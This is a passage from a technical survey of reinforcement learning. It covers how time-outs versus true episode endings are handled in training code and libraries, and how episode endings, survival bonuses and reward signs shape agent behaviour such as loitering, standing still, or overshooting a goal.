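The comparison scores policies over the fixed limit, which is the objective the time-aware version is trained on, so it doesn't show which policy would do better if the run went on. The time-aware version also didn't do better in every case. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons why agents without a clock often do reasonably well. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, as with the five-minute limit in Atari games. Some observations, such as the distance covered, indicate how much time has passed. The agent may seldom meet the same state at different times, and a low discount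 factor gives less weight to the rewards cut off by the limit.

### Old time-outs in a replay buffer

Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it, so a mislabelled time-out can do damage long after it happened. In 2017, Zhang and Sutton had found that learning suffers badly if the buffer is too large. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of their experiments, in which Q-learning has to find a path through a grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each step costs 1, one action in ten is random, and the limit is 200 steps. Averaged over 30 seeds, performance again fell quickly as the buffer grew. When they bootstrapped at time-outs, learning was much faster and the size of the buffer made almost no difference. (They describe the task as undiscounted in the text but give γ = 0.99 in the figure caption, so anyone repeating it would have to try both.)

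Their explanation is that the pattern of time-outs changes with the agent's behavior, which makes old records obsolete. The step cost probably makes this worse. If the algorithm counts a time-out as an ending, the cell where it happened looks like a goal, because the costs appear to stop there. The agent produces fewer of these records as it improves, but a large buffer keeps supplying the early ones long after a small buffer would have discarded them.

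Replay also complicates the correct method. PPO discards each batch of data after training on it, so a program can compute the bootstrapped value when the time-out happens and add it to the reward. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) explains why this fails for soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. By the time SAC samples the record, both the critic and the policy have changed, so the stored value is out of date. SAC needs the current critic's value for the action that the current policy would take in the final state. The program should instead store the final state and recompute the value every time SAC samples the record.

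### What the correction is worth in robot training

PPO judges each action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the critic expected. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation, which works backwards through the data:

δ = r + γ v̂(s') − v̂(s)

A = δ + γλ A'

Here A' is the advantage at the following step, and λ, often 0.95, controls how much later surprises count towards earlier actions. Any episode boundary removes the term γλA', because the following step belongs to another episode. Only a termination also removes γ v̂(s') from δ. Pardo and colleagues found that the estimator needs no other change.

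In the one-state task, suppose the critic already has the right value of 100. On an ordinary step, δ = 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. At a time-out counted as a termination, δ = 1 − 100 = −99. The recursion passes about 94 percent of each step's advantage back to the step before, so an action ten steps before the limit still gets an advantage of about −54. PPO would make these actions less likely, although there was nothing wrong with them.

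Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on a four-legged robot. In their main configuration, an episode lasts 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, and each policy update uses 24 steps from each of 4,096 robots simulated in parallel, so time-outs can fall anywhere in a batch. They found that many existing programs avoided the issue by assuming that time-outs never happen, or happen only on the last step of a batch. The critic can predict a fall from the robot's state, but it can't predict a time-out without knowing how much time has passed.

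Rudin and colleagues add the critic's estimate of future reward to the reward when an episode times out. On both flat and rough terrain, this raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent and greatly reduced the critic's error. The robots could still learn to walk without this change.

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested the same correction on simulated walking robots trained with TD3, another algorithm that uses a replay buffer, with ten seeds per experiment. The gains were largest for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily than the other robots. HalfCheetah has no fall condition, so all its episodes end at the time limit. Reda and colleagues caution that these benchmarks are fairly simple and that other algorithms may respond differently.

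Time-limit bootstrapping can help more when training episodes are short. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper and Walker2D with a limit of 300 steps, and on their endless cube-pushing task with a limit of 50, then evaluated the policies in much longer runs. Bootstrapping clearly beat standard PPO in all three tasks, with the widest gap in cube pushing. This fits the one-state calculation, where shortening episodes from 1,000 steps to 50 raises the error from 9 to 66.

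The harm from treating a time-out as a real ending depends heavily on how often time-outs happen and how much reward would have followed them. Rudin and colleagues' robots still learned to walk without the correction. For these reasons, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) probably overgeneralizes when it calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

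### Signals and automatic resets

An algorithm can only apply the right target if the environment reports which kind of ending occurred. Gym's single "done" signal did not distinguish time-outs from real endings, and in 2021 Rudin and colleagues noted that Stable-Baselines, a popular library of training algorithms, ignored the distinction. Another library, Spinning Up, worked around the problem by counting the steps itself. When the Gym maintainers introduced separate signals, Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* stated that a majority of deep reinforcement-learning implementations were incorrect for this reason, but gave no count.

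Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* shows the wrong and the right target next to each other. In the notation used here, with "done" and "terminated" equal to 1 or 0, they are

wrong: y = r + γ (1 − done) v̂(s')

right: y = r + γ (1 − terminated) v̂(s')

A program can use the new interface and still treat a time-out as a real ending. Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* offers a "simple migration" that merges the "terminated" and "truncated" signals back into "done", and says this works for many cases.

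Even with the right signal, the algorithm needs the final state to bootstrap from, and automatic resets can lose it. Training programs usually run many copies of an environment in parallel and restart each copy when its episode ends, without waiting for the rest. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes three ways to do this in Gymnasium.

| Reset mode | Observation returned when an episode ends | What the training program has to do |
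|---|---|---|
| Same-step | The first one of the new episode | Fetch the final observation from a side record before bootstrapping |
| Next-step | The final one of the old episode | Skip the following step, which only performs the reset |
| Disabled | The final one of the old episode | Reset the finished copies itself |

A program that confuses the modes bootstraps from the wrong state. The wheeled robot in the earlier example needs 40 steps to reach its mark for a reward of 1. If time runs out five steps before it arrives, the correct continuation value is 0.96. In same-step mode, a program that overlooks the side record instead uses the value of the new starting position, 0.68. In next-step mode, a program that fails to skip the reset step trains on a jump from the old episode's final state to the new episode's start, as though the robot had moved there. This corrupts the value estimate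 for the final state, which is the estimate used to bootstrap at a time limit.

The mistake is easy to make. *The Value of Autoresetting*, a tutorial on this subject, builds a mask that marks which steps to keep, but its printed sample code inverts the episode-over signal for every step of a batch except the first, so the first entry means the opposite of the rest.

Gymnasium's default also changed, from same-step mode to next-step mode in version 1.0. Version 1.1 keeps that default but supports all three modes, because some users needed the old behavior. Towers writes that training code has to target one specific mode, since the modes differ in the number of calls per episode. Version 1.1 blocked some add-ons that process observations from running in same-step mode, because they would have missed the final observation in the side record. A critic trained on rescaled inputs would then have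 received an unscaled one at the point where it had to bootstrap.

Speed is one reason for the next-step default. In same-step mode, the whole batch may have to wait for one copy's slow reset, while in next-step mode the reset takes the place of a step. *Jumanji* (2023), a suite of environments for graphics processors, has a wrapper that resets a finished copy automatically and marks the boundary with a discount of 0. *Design Decisions*, a document for the gxm library, explains that handling truncation properly requires a second observation, the true next state before the reset, and that the usual list of return values has no good place for it.

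### Faults that raise no error

These mistakes don't crash the program, and the policy usually still improves. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often such faults would be noticed. They trained PPO on four simulated tasks and deliberately corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training program. They rounded observations, actions, rewards or final observations, or replaced them with zeros, old values or values from a neighbouring copy of the environment. They also invented endings, left out time limits and reported time limits as terminations. On Hopper, they also reported falls as time limits. Each fault affected a single value, 1 percent of the values or all of them (with two further levels on one task), with three seeds each.

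The usual check is whether the learning curve goes up. Unless a fault affected every value, a preset threshold on the improvement caught at most 10 percent of corrupted runs. A comparison with ten fault-free runs caught at most 21 percent. Of the 728 corrupted runs that passed both checks, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below those from fault-free runs. So most of these faults changed the training run without visibly harming the policy.

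Neither learning-curve check detected time limits reported as terminations in any Pendulum run, even when every time limit was mislabelled. The final network weights still differed from the fault-free ones each time. The checks may have missed the error because Pendulum's reward is a penalty, with a best possible return of 0, and the penalty nearly vanishes once the pendulum is balanced. If a trained policy has balanced it before time runs out, the future value that the algorithm wrongly sets to zero is already close to zero. In a task with a reward of 1 per step, the same mislabelling would remove a value of up to 100.

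Two checks on the run itself did better. One compares the final weights with those of a fault-free run with the same seed, which only works when training is exactly repeatable. In the other, which Gou and Lu call a step ledger, the environment and the training program each record what they sent and received, and the two records are compared step by step. The ledger located the fault in all 585 corrupted runs where Gou and Lu used it, and on Pendulum it added a median of 3 percent to the training time. A simpler log of the number, length and return of episodes did not detect time limits reported as terminations, because the mislabelling changes none of these.

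On Hopper, 12 corrupted runs ended with weights identical to those of the fault-free runs. In these 12, the fault had changed a single final observation after a fall. Stable-Baselines3, the successor to the library that Rudin and colleagues criticised, reads the final observation only after a time limit, so the altered value never entered training.

Gou and Lu also list faults of this kind in widely used software, but they don't estimate how common such faults are. In same-step mode, the episode statistics in Gymnasium 1.3 left out the first reward of every episode except the first in each environment copy, and counted those episodes as one step too short. Version 1.4 fixed this. SuperSuit, a library of multi-agent tools, let the reset overwrite the final observation. A program for training teams of agents treated the filler steps of dead agents as real experience.

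Their experiments used only dense rewards and PPO, which has no replay buffer. They caution that undetected faults may do more harm with sparse rewards, long horizons or replay. In the grid experiment of Pardo and colleagues, for example, treating time-outs as endings slowed learning severely once the replay buffer was large.

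## When does an agent seek or avoid the end of an episode?

An ending can change the best behavior even when the training program labels it correctly. The value of the future after a termination is 0, so the agent does best to postpone the ending if continuing is worth more than 0, and to end the episode as soon as it can, even by falling over, if continuing is worth less.

### Loitering and early ending

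Suppose a robot earns 0.1 per step, plus 5 for reaching a goal that ends the episode, with γ = 0.99. Wandering forever is worth 0.1/(1−0.99) = 10. A robot right next to the goal can take the 5 now, or wander for one more step and then take it, which is worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05. The same comparison holds at every later step, so the best policy never enters the goal. This behavior is called loitering, and the robot avoids it only if the goal is worth more than 10. Without the 0.1 per step, each step of delay would reduce the goal's discounted value by 1 percent, and the robot would go straight in.

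Now suppose that each step costs 1, that reaching the goal ends the episode with no further reward, and that driving off the edge of a table ends it with a penalty of 50. A route of n steps to the goal costs

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(n−1) = 100 × (1 − 0.99^n)

Suppose a robot on a table receives −1 per step until it reaches its goal, and −50 if it drives off the edge, which also ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, the step penalties total 49.5 if the goal is 68 steps away and 50.02 if it is 69. A robot at the edge therefore gets a higher return by driving off if the goal is 69 or more steps away. The step penalties of an endless run total 100, so a penalty above 100 for driving off would make it the worse choice at any distance. Without discounting, no fixed penalty would be large enough for every distance.

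Both examples follow from the effect of adding a constant c to every reward. In a task without endings, this adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. In a task with endings, it adds c(1−γ^n)/(1−γ) to the return of an episode of n steps, so longer episodes gain more when c is positive and lose more when c is negative. The shift is harmless only if the absorbing state also gives a reward of c at every step, which is equivalent to a single reward of c/(1−γ) on entering it.

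Agents can also get stuck beside a goal when finishing would give a higher return. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), a study of reward design for simulated people who press buttons, found that every model trained without a bonus for completing the task failed. The simulated finger usually touched the button from the side, which maximised the reward for being close but did not end the episode, and the total return was lower than it could have been. In the choice reaction task, where the model has to press the correct one of several buttons, the agents did not learn from the bonus alone, but they did when the reward combined it with a distance term.

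### Survival bonuses for walking robots

Most simulated walking tasks give a survival bonus for every step on which the robot has not fallen. In OpenAI Gym's Humanoid task the bonus was 5, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps collected 5,000 from the bonus alone. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a method that makes random changes to the policy's parameters and keeps what works. With the bonus, the method found policies that stood still for all 1,000 steps. A robot has to risk falling to learn to walk, and the bonus discourages policies that fall early. When the researchers subtracted the bonus during training, at least one version of the method solved each of the six locomotion tasks.

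Removing the bonus does not help every algorithm. In 2020, Reda and colleagues trained a two-legged walker using TD3 with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, and tested all the policies without it. A bonus of 1 worked clearly best. With no bonus, TD3 got stuck on a policy of falling forward, and with a bonus of 5 the walker balanced but never took a step.

Both papers describe standing still as a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes only make worse. A large survival bonus can also make it the best policy overall. Suppose walking earns 2 per step for speed but has a 1 percent chance of a fall at each step, while standing earns nothing for speed and never leads to a fall. With a survival bonus of b per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, walking has a value of (2 + b)/0.0199 and standing has a value of b/0.01. With a bonus of 1, walking is better, at 151 to 100. With a bonus of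 5, standing is better, at 500 to 352. Standing becomes the better policy when the bonus exceeds about 2.

Survival bonuses are still common. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) gives the bonus a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for two terms that reward a simulated rat for matching a target speed, and justifies it as a way to discourage early termination "without shaping behavior". The bonus doesn't affect the choice among gaits that never lead to a fall, because they all earn the same bonus, but it does affect the choice between gaits with different risks of falling, as the walking example shows.

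Other designers add the bonus because their agents would otherwise end episodes on purpose. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) rewards a robot for imitating a reference motion and penalizes large torques and jerky actions. It adds a survival reward to keep the robot from seeking an early end at the start of training. This is probably because an untrained policy gets little reward for imitation but still receives the penalties, so each further step adds a negative reward. *HuMBLE* (2026), which also trains walking robots, uses a constant survival reward partly to keep the total reward positive.

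Simulators also differ in the reward they give on the last step. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists three cases. For the four-legged Go1 robot, the reward at each step cannot go below zero, so continuing never earns less reward than ending the episode. Ant gives its bonus of 1 even on the step that ends the episode, and the paper's version of HalfCheetah, which can end early, subtracts 1 on that step. These amounts are small compared with the future bonuses lost in a fall.

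A penalty for falling is harder to set. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, a workflow for training humanoid robots, point out that a fixed penalty must be lower than the value of every state in which an episode can end. Otherwise an agent that expects negative returns does better by falling, like the robot at the edge of the table. They replace the penalty with a rule based on the critic's estimate:

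- After any ending, add the discounted value that the critic assigns to the final state, as if the episode had continued.
- Then subtract 5 for a bad ending such as a fall, add 5 for a good one such as reaching a goal, and add nothing for a time-out.

A fall is then worse than continuing, and reaching the goal is better, whatever continuing is worth, so the agent also has no reason to loiter. Zhao and colleagues rescale the rewards first, so they can use an offset of 5 in every task. They give its effective size as 500 for γ = 0.99, which is correct if the final state's estimate feeds back into its own target, because v = −5 + 0.99v gives v = −500.

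### Rewards learned from an expert

In imitation learning, the agent gets recordings of an expert instead of a hand-written reward. One family of methods trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D(s, a) is close to 1 if action a in state s looks like the expert's and close to 0 if it looks like the agent's. The agent earns a reward for fooling it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the usual formulas for this reward favour long or short episodes whatever the expert did:

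- −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it works as a survival bonus.
- log D is never positive, so it works as a cost per step.
- log D − log(1 − D) can have either sign. Early in training, though, the discriminator easily recognises the agent, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early.

Their example has two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, which makes up half of each policy's steps. It gives D = 2/3 for the move to the goal, which makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other policy's. It gives D = 0 for the move back. Under the first formula, with natural logarithms, the rewards for these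 three moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted return of 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The detour has the higher return unless γ is below about 0.73.

Kostrikov and colleagues also ran the first formula with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same reward. In Hopper, the agent still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's score, and beat a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's real reward includes 1 for every step the robot stays up, so a robot that only avoids falling for 1,000 steps would score about as much. The agent learned from episodes ending when the robot fell, without any help from the expert.

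The same formula failed completely on two tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible, even though the agent had 600 demonstrations by people wearing virtual-reality headsets.

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too. They add an input that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and extend every recorded episode that really ended with a step from the absorbing state to itself. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert reached an ending or avoided it. If D is 1/2 for everything the expert does in the three-state example, including resting in the absorbing state, the expert's route is worth 69.3. The detour is worth 68.6, because one of its steps gives no reward. With this change, the agent quickly learned the two robot-arm tasks. They also tried adding the absorbing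 state's whole future reward all at once, which is mathematically equivalent, but training was much less stable.

The documentation of imitation, a software library for imitation learning, warns users against tasks with variable episode lengths. Variable lengths can speed up ordinary reinforcement learning by cutting off stretches in which the agent's actions no longer matter, but someone has to design the ending for each task by hand.

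Another solution is to choose the sign of the reward to suit the task. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improve a large pretrained robot model on six manipulation tasks, in which success leads to an absorbing state. They note that with positive learned rewards such agents "stay alive" and never complete the task. They therefore cap the learned reward and subtract its maximum, so that the reward is never positive. The method reached a success rate of at least 90 percent on five of the six tasks, though they did not test the contribution of the shift separately. The shift suits only tasks in which ending is good. In a task where episodes end in a fall, it would encourage the agent to fall early.

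### Death in an idealised agent

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of the result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment but that no computer could run. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, after which the agent no longer observes or acts. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the chance of death is 0.1.

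They proved that the agent behaves exactly as if death led to a state with reward 0 forever, although the model does not explicitly include such a state. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a version of the agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain death, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, this version takes such an action as soon as one is available. In an environment without death, adding the same constant to every reward would not change its behavior.

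AIXI has to learn its environment, and it learns about danger only from the steps it survives. Suppose it compares a world with a 1 percent risk of death per step to an otherwise identical safe world. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps they are about 1/23,000 of their starting value. Nothing it observes can raise them again, because it would have to die to get the evidence. Its estimated risk of death on its actual path therefore goes to 0, whatever the true risk is. Its estimate can stay high for actions it never takes. For example, if it never jumps off a cliff, it can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

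Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent given them would destroy itself once it became able to, instead of improving itself further. They call the proposal tentative and add that a self-destructive agent would itself be dangerous. They also caution that agents people can build may behave differently from their idealised ones.

### Paying for time until arrival

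A constant penalty per step, with the episode ending at the goal, gives a robot an incentive to reach the goal quickly, as long as no other ending leads to a smaller total penalty. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this the minimum-time formulation in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. They compared it with two alternatives on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target and keep it there.

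| Formulation | Reward per step | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | Until the fingertip is in the target with almost no speed |

In the minimum-time version, a time-out does not end the episode. The software moves the arm to a new starting position, leaves the target where it was and subtracts a penalty for the time a reset would take on a real robot. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an agent that times out three times and then arrives after 25 steps gets a total reward of −3 × 120 − 25 = −385. If the count restarted after each time-out, the agent would appear to have needed only 25 steps.

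Vasan and colleagues trained 30 policies per formulation with SAC and ran each one for 500 episodes of 5,000 steps, five times the length of the fixed training episodes. Policies learned fastest with the guiding reward, and learning was slowest and most variable with the minimum-time reward. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one, which has a smaller target. They also stayed on the target longer, earning more than 500 extra reward. On the easy version, they scored about as well under the guiding reward as the policies trained with it, and on the hard version they scored better.

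The sign rule suggests that the contact reward was not the problem. Subtracting 1 from it at every step gives 0 inside the target and −1 outside. For an arm that stays in the target, this is the same as the minimum-time reward, which also gives 0 after arrival. In an endless run, the same fast route is therefore best under both rewards, apart from the speed condition. The slower policies, trained on the contact reward, had probably not reached its optimum, and the minimum-time policies scored higher on that reward than they did.

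It is more surprising that the minimum-time policies stayed on the target, since nothing rewarded them for staying. The speed condition may explain it. An arm that enters the target too fast has to keep acting inside it until it slows down, so these policies practised braking there. The other policies often failed to come to rest. Robots can overshoot in tasks that reward only the fastest arrival, as *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found with a simulated ant.

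A reward of −1 per step gives the agent no information about which way to go until it has reached the goal at least once, so learning with the minimum-time formulation depends on reaching the goal by chance early on. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy hit the target in 20,000 steps under various time limits, and found that more hits were associated with better learning. They recommend at least 10 hits, and treat the time limit as a setting to tune, since changing it doesn't change the task. On a real Franka robot arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits each, and a limit of 30 seconds gave 7.8. Four real robots then learned to reach targets from camera images in 1.1 to 4.4 hours of experience, not counting resets. On the two arms where they also trained policies with a guiding reward, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster but held the target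 longer.

In some tasks with a penalty for each step, the time limit does not matter. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) trained agents on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to get out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step and random resets at various rates. Over 2,048 runs per rate, the learning curves largely overlapped, and the highest rates did slightly worse. According to the paper, the penalty provides a learning signal at every step, so exploration is no longer the bottleneck. Exploration can still be the bottleneck in harder tasks. Scherer and colleagues ran their algorithm with a reward of −1 per step in place of the learned one, and without the term that keeps the policy close to the expert's. On a task that requires precise insertion, this version scored 4.83 on a scale from 0 (always successful during training)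 to 5 (never successful), and the full method scored 1.04.

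## What does a policy do after it has reached its goal?

Vasan and colleagues trained robot arms to reach their targets as fast as possible, and the arms stayed there although nothing rewarded them for staying. Other policies trained to arrive quickly overshoot, knock the object they were moving out of place, or fall over once they get there. Post-goal wandering means leaving the goal region after reaching it. Dithering is a milder problem, in which the agent makes small back-and-forth movements near a state without making progress or coming to rest.

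### The fastest way in

Suppose a mass moves along a line and can accelerate by at most 1 unit per second squared in either direction. It starts at rest, 8 units from the centre of a goal region that is 1 unit wide. At full acceleration it reaches the centre in 4 seconds, since 4²/2 = 8, and is then moving at 4 units per second. It crosses the region in about 0.25 seconds. The fastest way to stop at the centre is to accelerate fully over the first 4 units and brake fully over the last 4, which takes about 5.7 seconds.

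The first-hitting time is the time until the agent first enters the goal region. Here it is 3.9 seconds at full acceleration and 4.7 seconds for the approach that ends at rest, so an objective based on first-hitting time favours full acceleration. What the mass does after entering the region doesn't affect the score. If it brakes at full force from the centre, it stops 8 units past the centre. If it always accelerates at full force towards the centre, it swings forever between points 8 units to either side, completing a round trip every 16 seconds. It passes through the region twice per trip and spends about 3 percent of its time there. A mass that comes to rest in the region and stays is there for 11.3 of the first 16 seconds.

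A bang-bang control only takes its extreme values. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* attributes overshooting to bang-bang control, the usual solution when the objective is to minimise a hitting time. But the approach that ends at rest is also bang-bang, with full acceleration followed by full braking. The two plans differ because the best plan never brakes if the mass may enter the region at any speed, but brakes from halfway if the mass has to reach the centre at zero speed.

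### Why policies wander and dither

One cause is missing data. If every training episode ends at the goal, the network has to extrapolate to the states beyond it. If the mass always started on the left, the network learned to apply full thrust to the right in every state it met. The simplest extrapolation is to keep thrusting right, so the mass never comes back. If some episodes started on the right, the network also learned to thrust left from there, which probably produces the endless swing. A designer can add an action for stopping, but the agent then has to learn when to use it. In *StopWatch* (2026), an agent came within 0.25 metres of its goal in 76 percent of episodes but succeeded in only 52 percent.

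Data from after the agent reaches its goal don't help if the objective ignores them. Some goal-reaching methods, such as *GCHR* (2025), treat goal states as absorbing, meaning that an agent that reaches one stays there whatever it does. Under that assumption, the policy that arrives soonest also spends the most time at the goal. In a continued run the assumption is false, and the policy that arrives soonest may swing past the goal.

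Policies also dither near the goal because actions there have almost the same value. Suppose a robot moves 0.01 units per step and receives a penalty at each step equal to its distance from a mark. If it takes one step in the wrong direction and then acts correctly, it passes through two extra positions. At 100 steps from the mark, these add penalties of 1.01 and 1.00, for a total loss of 2.01 without discounting. At one step from the mark, the loss is only 0.03. A critic with errors of about 0.1 can therefore identify the right direction from five or more steps away, where the loss is at least 0.11. Closer in, the loss is smaller than the errors, and the robot may shuffle back and forth.

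If the reward is −1 outside the goal region and 0 inside it, all actions that let the agent stay inside have the same value, so training does not favor one over another.

Training can also teach the policy to jitter. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), the random noise that algorithms add to actions for exploration causes rapid changes in action that sometimes earn high rewards, so the policy learns to reproduce them. On a real robot, sensor noise and imperfect motors amplify these changes until they are visible.

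### Success and occupancy

Two measures help tell these behaviors apart. The success rate, or success at least once, is the share of runs in which the agent enters the goal region at any time within H steps. Goal occupancy is the average number of those H steps that it spends inside the region. The swinging mass has a success rate of 100 percent but spends about 3 percent of the run inside the region.

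*Survival Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, shows how far apart the two can be for simulated robots. The method takes its name from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a patient's death. Here the event is arrival at the goal. The critic estimates the probability of arriving at each step, given that the agent has not arrived before. The value of an action then follows from the first-hitting time T:

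Q = −Σ γ^t Pr(T > t)

This is the expected discounted sum of a penalty of 1 per step until arrival. A training run that stops after c steps without reaching the goal counts only as evidence that T is larger than c, not that the agent would never have arrived, so the method avoids treating a time-out as a real ending.

The original method counts the first step inside the region as arrival. The new version counts arrival only if the agent stays inside for k steps in a row, and T becomes the time until such a stay begins. An agent that enters and leaves immediately continues to be penalized. Setting k to 1 recovers the original method. Nothing else in the algorithm has to change, because the policy still receives a single goal as input and only the critic handles sequences of k positions.

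The researchers tested the method with runs of 1,000 steps. With k = 1, a simulated humanoid's success rate rose from below 40 percent with 4-layer networks to 100 percent with 32-layer networks. Its occupancy was negligible at every depth because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over when it got there. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target had a similar problem. Its success rate rose from roughly 40 to 90 percent with depth, but its occupancy stayed near zero because it hit the cube so hard that the cube slid past the target.

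A four-legged ant in a maze did well on both measures with k = 1, reaching a success rate of 100 percent and an occupancy above 800 steps. It overshot the goal slightly, then turned around and stayed there. Its objective also did not count what happened after arrival, but an ant that arrives too fast is still on its feet and can correct the error, whereas the humanoid cannot once it has fallen.

With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down before the target and its occupancy reached nearly 600 steps. With k = 20, the arm did about as well as possible on both measures.

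The paper also measured an exit probability, using 200 runs per condition and 16-layer networks. It considers only runs in which the agent has completed a stay of k steps in the region. The exit probability p is the largest share of these runs in which the agent is outside the region at any one later step. For the humanoid, p was about 1.0 at k = 1, stayed near 1.0 up to k = 8, and fell to about 0.75 at k = 16 and 0.43 at k = 32. The arm needed much less practice, with p falling from about 1.0 at k = 1 to about 0.30 at k = 4 and about 0 at k = 32. The paper's explanation is that a cube stays where the arm leaves it, while a humanoid has to keep balancing.

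The exit probability gives a lower bound on occupancy:

occupancy ≥ (1 − p) × (H − average time until the stay begins)

A run without a completed stay counts as H in the average. If the humanoid needed 150 steps on average, the bound for p = 0.43 would be 0.57 × 850, or about 485 steps. The measured occupancy was about 500, and the measurements were generally close to the bound.

The new objective still ignores everything after the kth step, so it is not obvious why it should produce stays of hundreds of steps. The point mass example may explain this. A mass that enters the region faster than 1.41 cannot stop before the far edge, and even under full braking it leaves in less than 1.41 seconds. If the required stay is longer than that, which means a k of about 30 at 20 actions per second, the mass has to enter slowly enough to stop. If the required stay were only 0.4 seconds, or 8 steps, the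 mass could enter at a speed of 2.7 and would end up well past the region even under full braking. The humanoid may likewise have been able to meet a short stay requirement even though it fell.

The method adds a setting that the designer has to tune. The researchers needed only the values 1, 20 and 32 across 12 tasks, but the right value depends on how hard it is for the body to come to rest. On one task, in which an arm has to push a cube to a harder target, the method did worse than the strongest earlier method. The arm rarely touched the cube during exploration, and a longer stay does not fix that.

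### Practice at staying

An agent can also learn to stay because its training data contain many examples of staying. The evidence comes from *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026), which builds on contrastive reinforcement learning. In that method, the critic learns to distinguish goals the agent later reached from other goals. The policy normally receives the goal as raw coordinates. In the paper's version, it receives the direction and distance to the goal in the critic's internal representation, which partly reflects walls and other obstacles.

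This policy was trained in two ways. In one, the agent always headed for the final goal while collecting data. In the other, it headed for waypoints, previously visited states that the critic rated as useful for reaching the goal, and the software kept each waypoint fixed for 25 steps. An agent that arrived early spent the remaining steps at the waypoint, and the algorithm could use those steps as examples of holding a goal. After training, all the policies headed directly for the final goal.

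For each run of 1,000 steps in which the agent arrived, Swaminathan and colleagues calculated the percentage of the remaining steps that it spent in the goal region:

| Task | Contrastive learning | Direction input with waypoints | Direction input without waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, big maze | 80 | 57 | 66 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 70 | 57 | 56 |
| Ant, U-shaped maze | 87 | 66 | 86 |
| Ant pushing a block aside | 77 | 65 | 81 |
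| Ant moving a ball | 49 | 43 | 47 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, easy | 79 | 63 | 44 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, hard | 69 | 66 | 39 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, hard and far | 60 | 61 | 36 |

Practice with waypoints made a clear difference in the cylinder tasks, and on the two hard versions the ranges across training seeds did not overlap. The agent without waypoints had the higher success rate on both, at 69 against 48 percent on the hard version and 54 against 47 percent on the far one. But it spent fewer steps near the goal, 247 against 281 on the hard version and 176 against 261 on the far one. Of these two differences in steps, only the one on the far version was statistically significant. Success rates alone would therefore favor the agent that is worse at keeping the cylinder at the goal.

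In the ant tasks, waypoints brought no such benefit. Contrastive learning without waypoints stayed longer after arrival in all three mazes, probably because an ant that reaches the final goal during data collection gets hundreds of further steps there. Its figures for the cylinder tasks are less reliable. In the easy version, it arrived in only 4.4 percent of runs, and the 79 percent in the table averages seeds that ranged from 32 to 100. The percentage also covers only successful runs, which favours a method that arrives only when the task happens to be easy.

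The table leaves out a humanoid in a U-shaped maze because it seldom reached the goal. At the end of training, only the version with waypoints reached it, in 8.4 percent of episodes. That version spent an average of 3.6 steps near the goal. This average includes the episodes in which it never arrived, so it corresponds to roughly 43 steps per successful episode, out of 1,000. The success rate and the average number of steps near the goal both varied so much across the five seeds that their confidence intervals include zero.

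### Rewarding occupancy or a slow arrival

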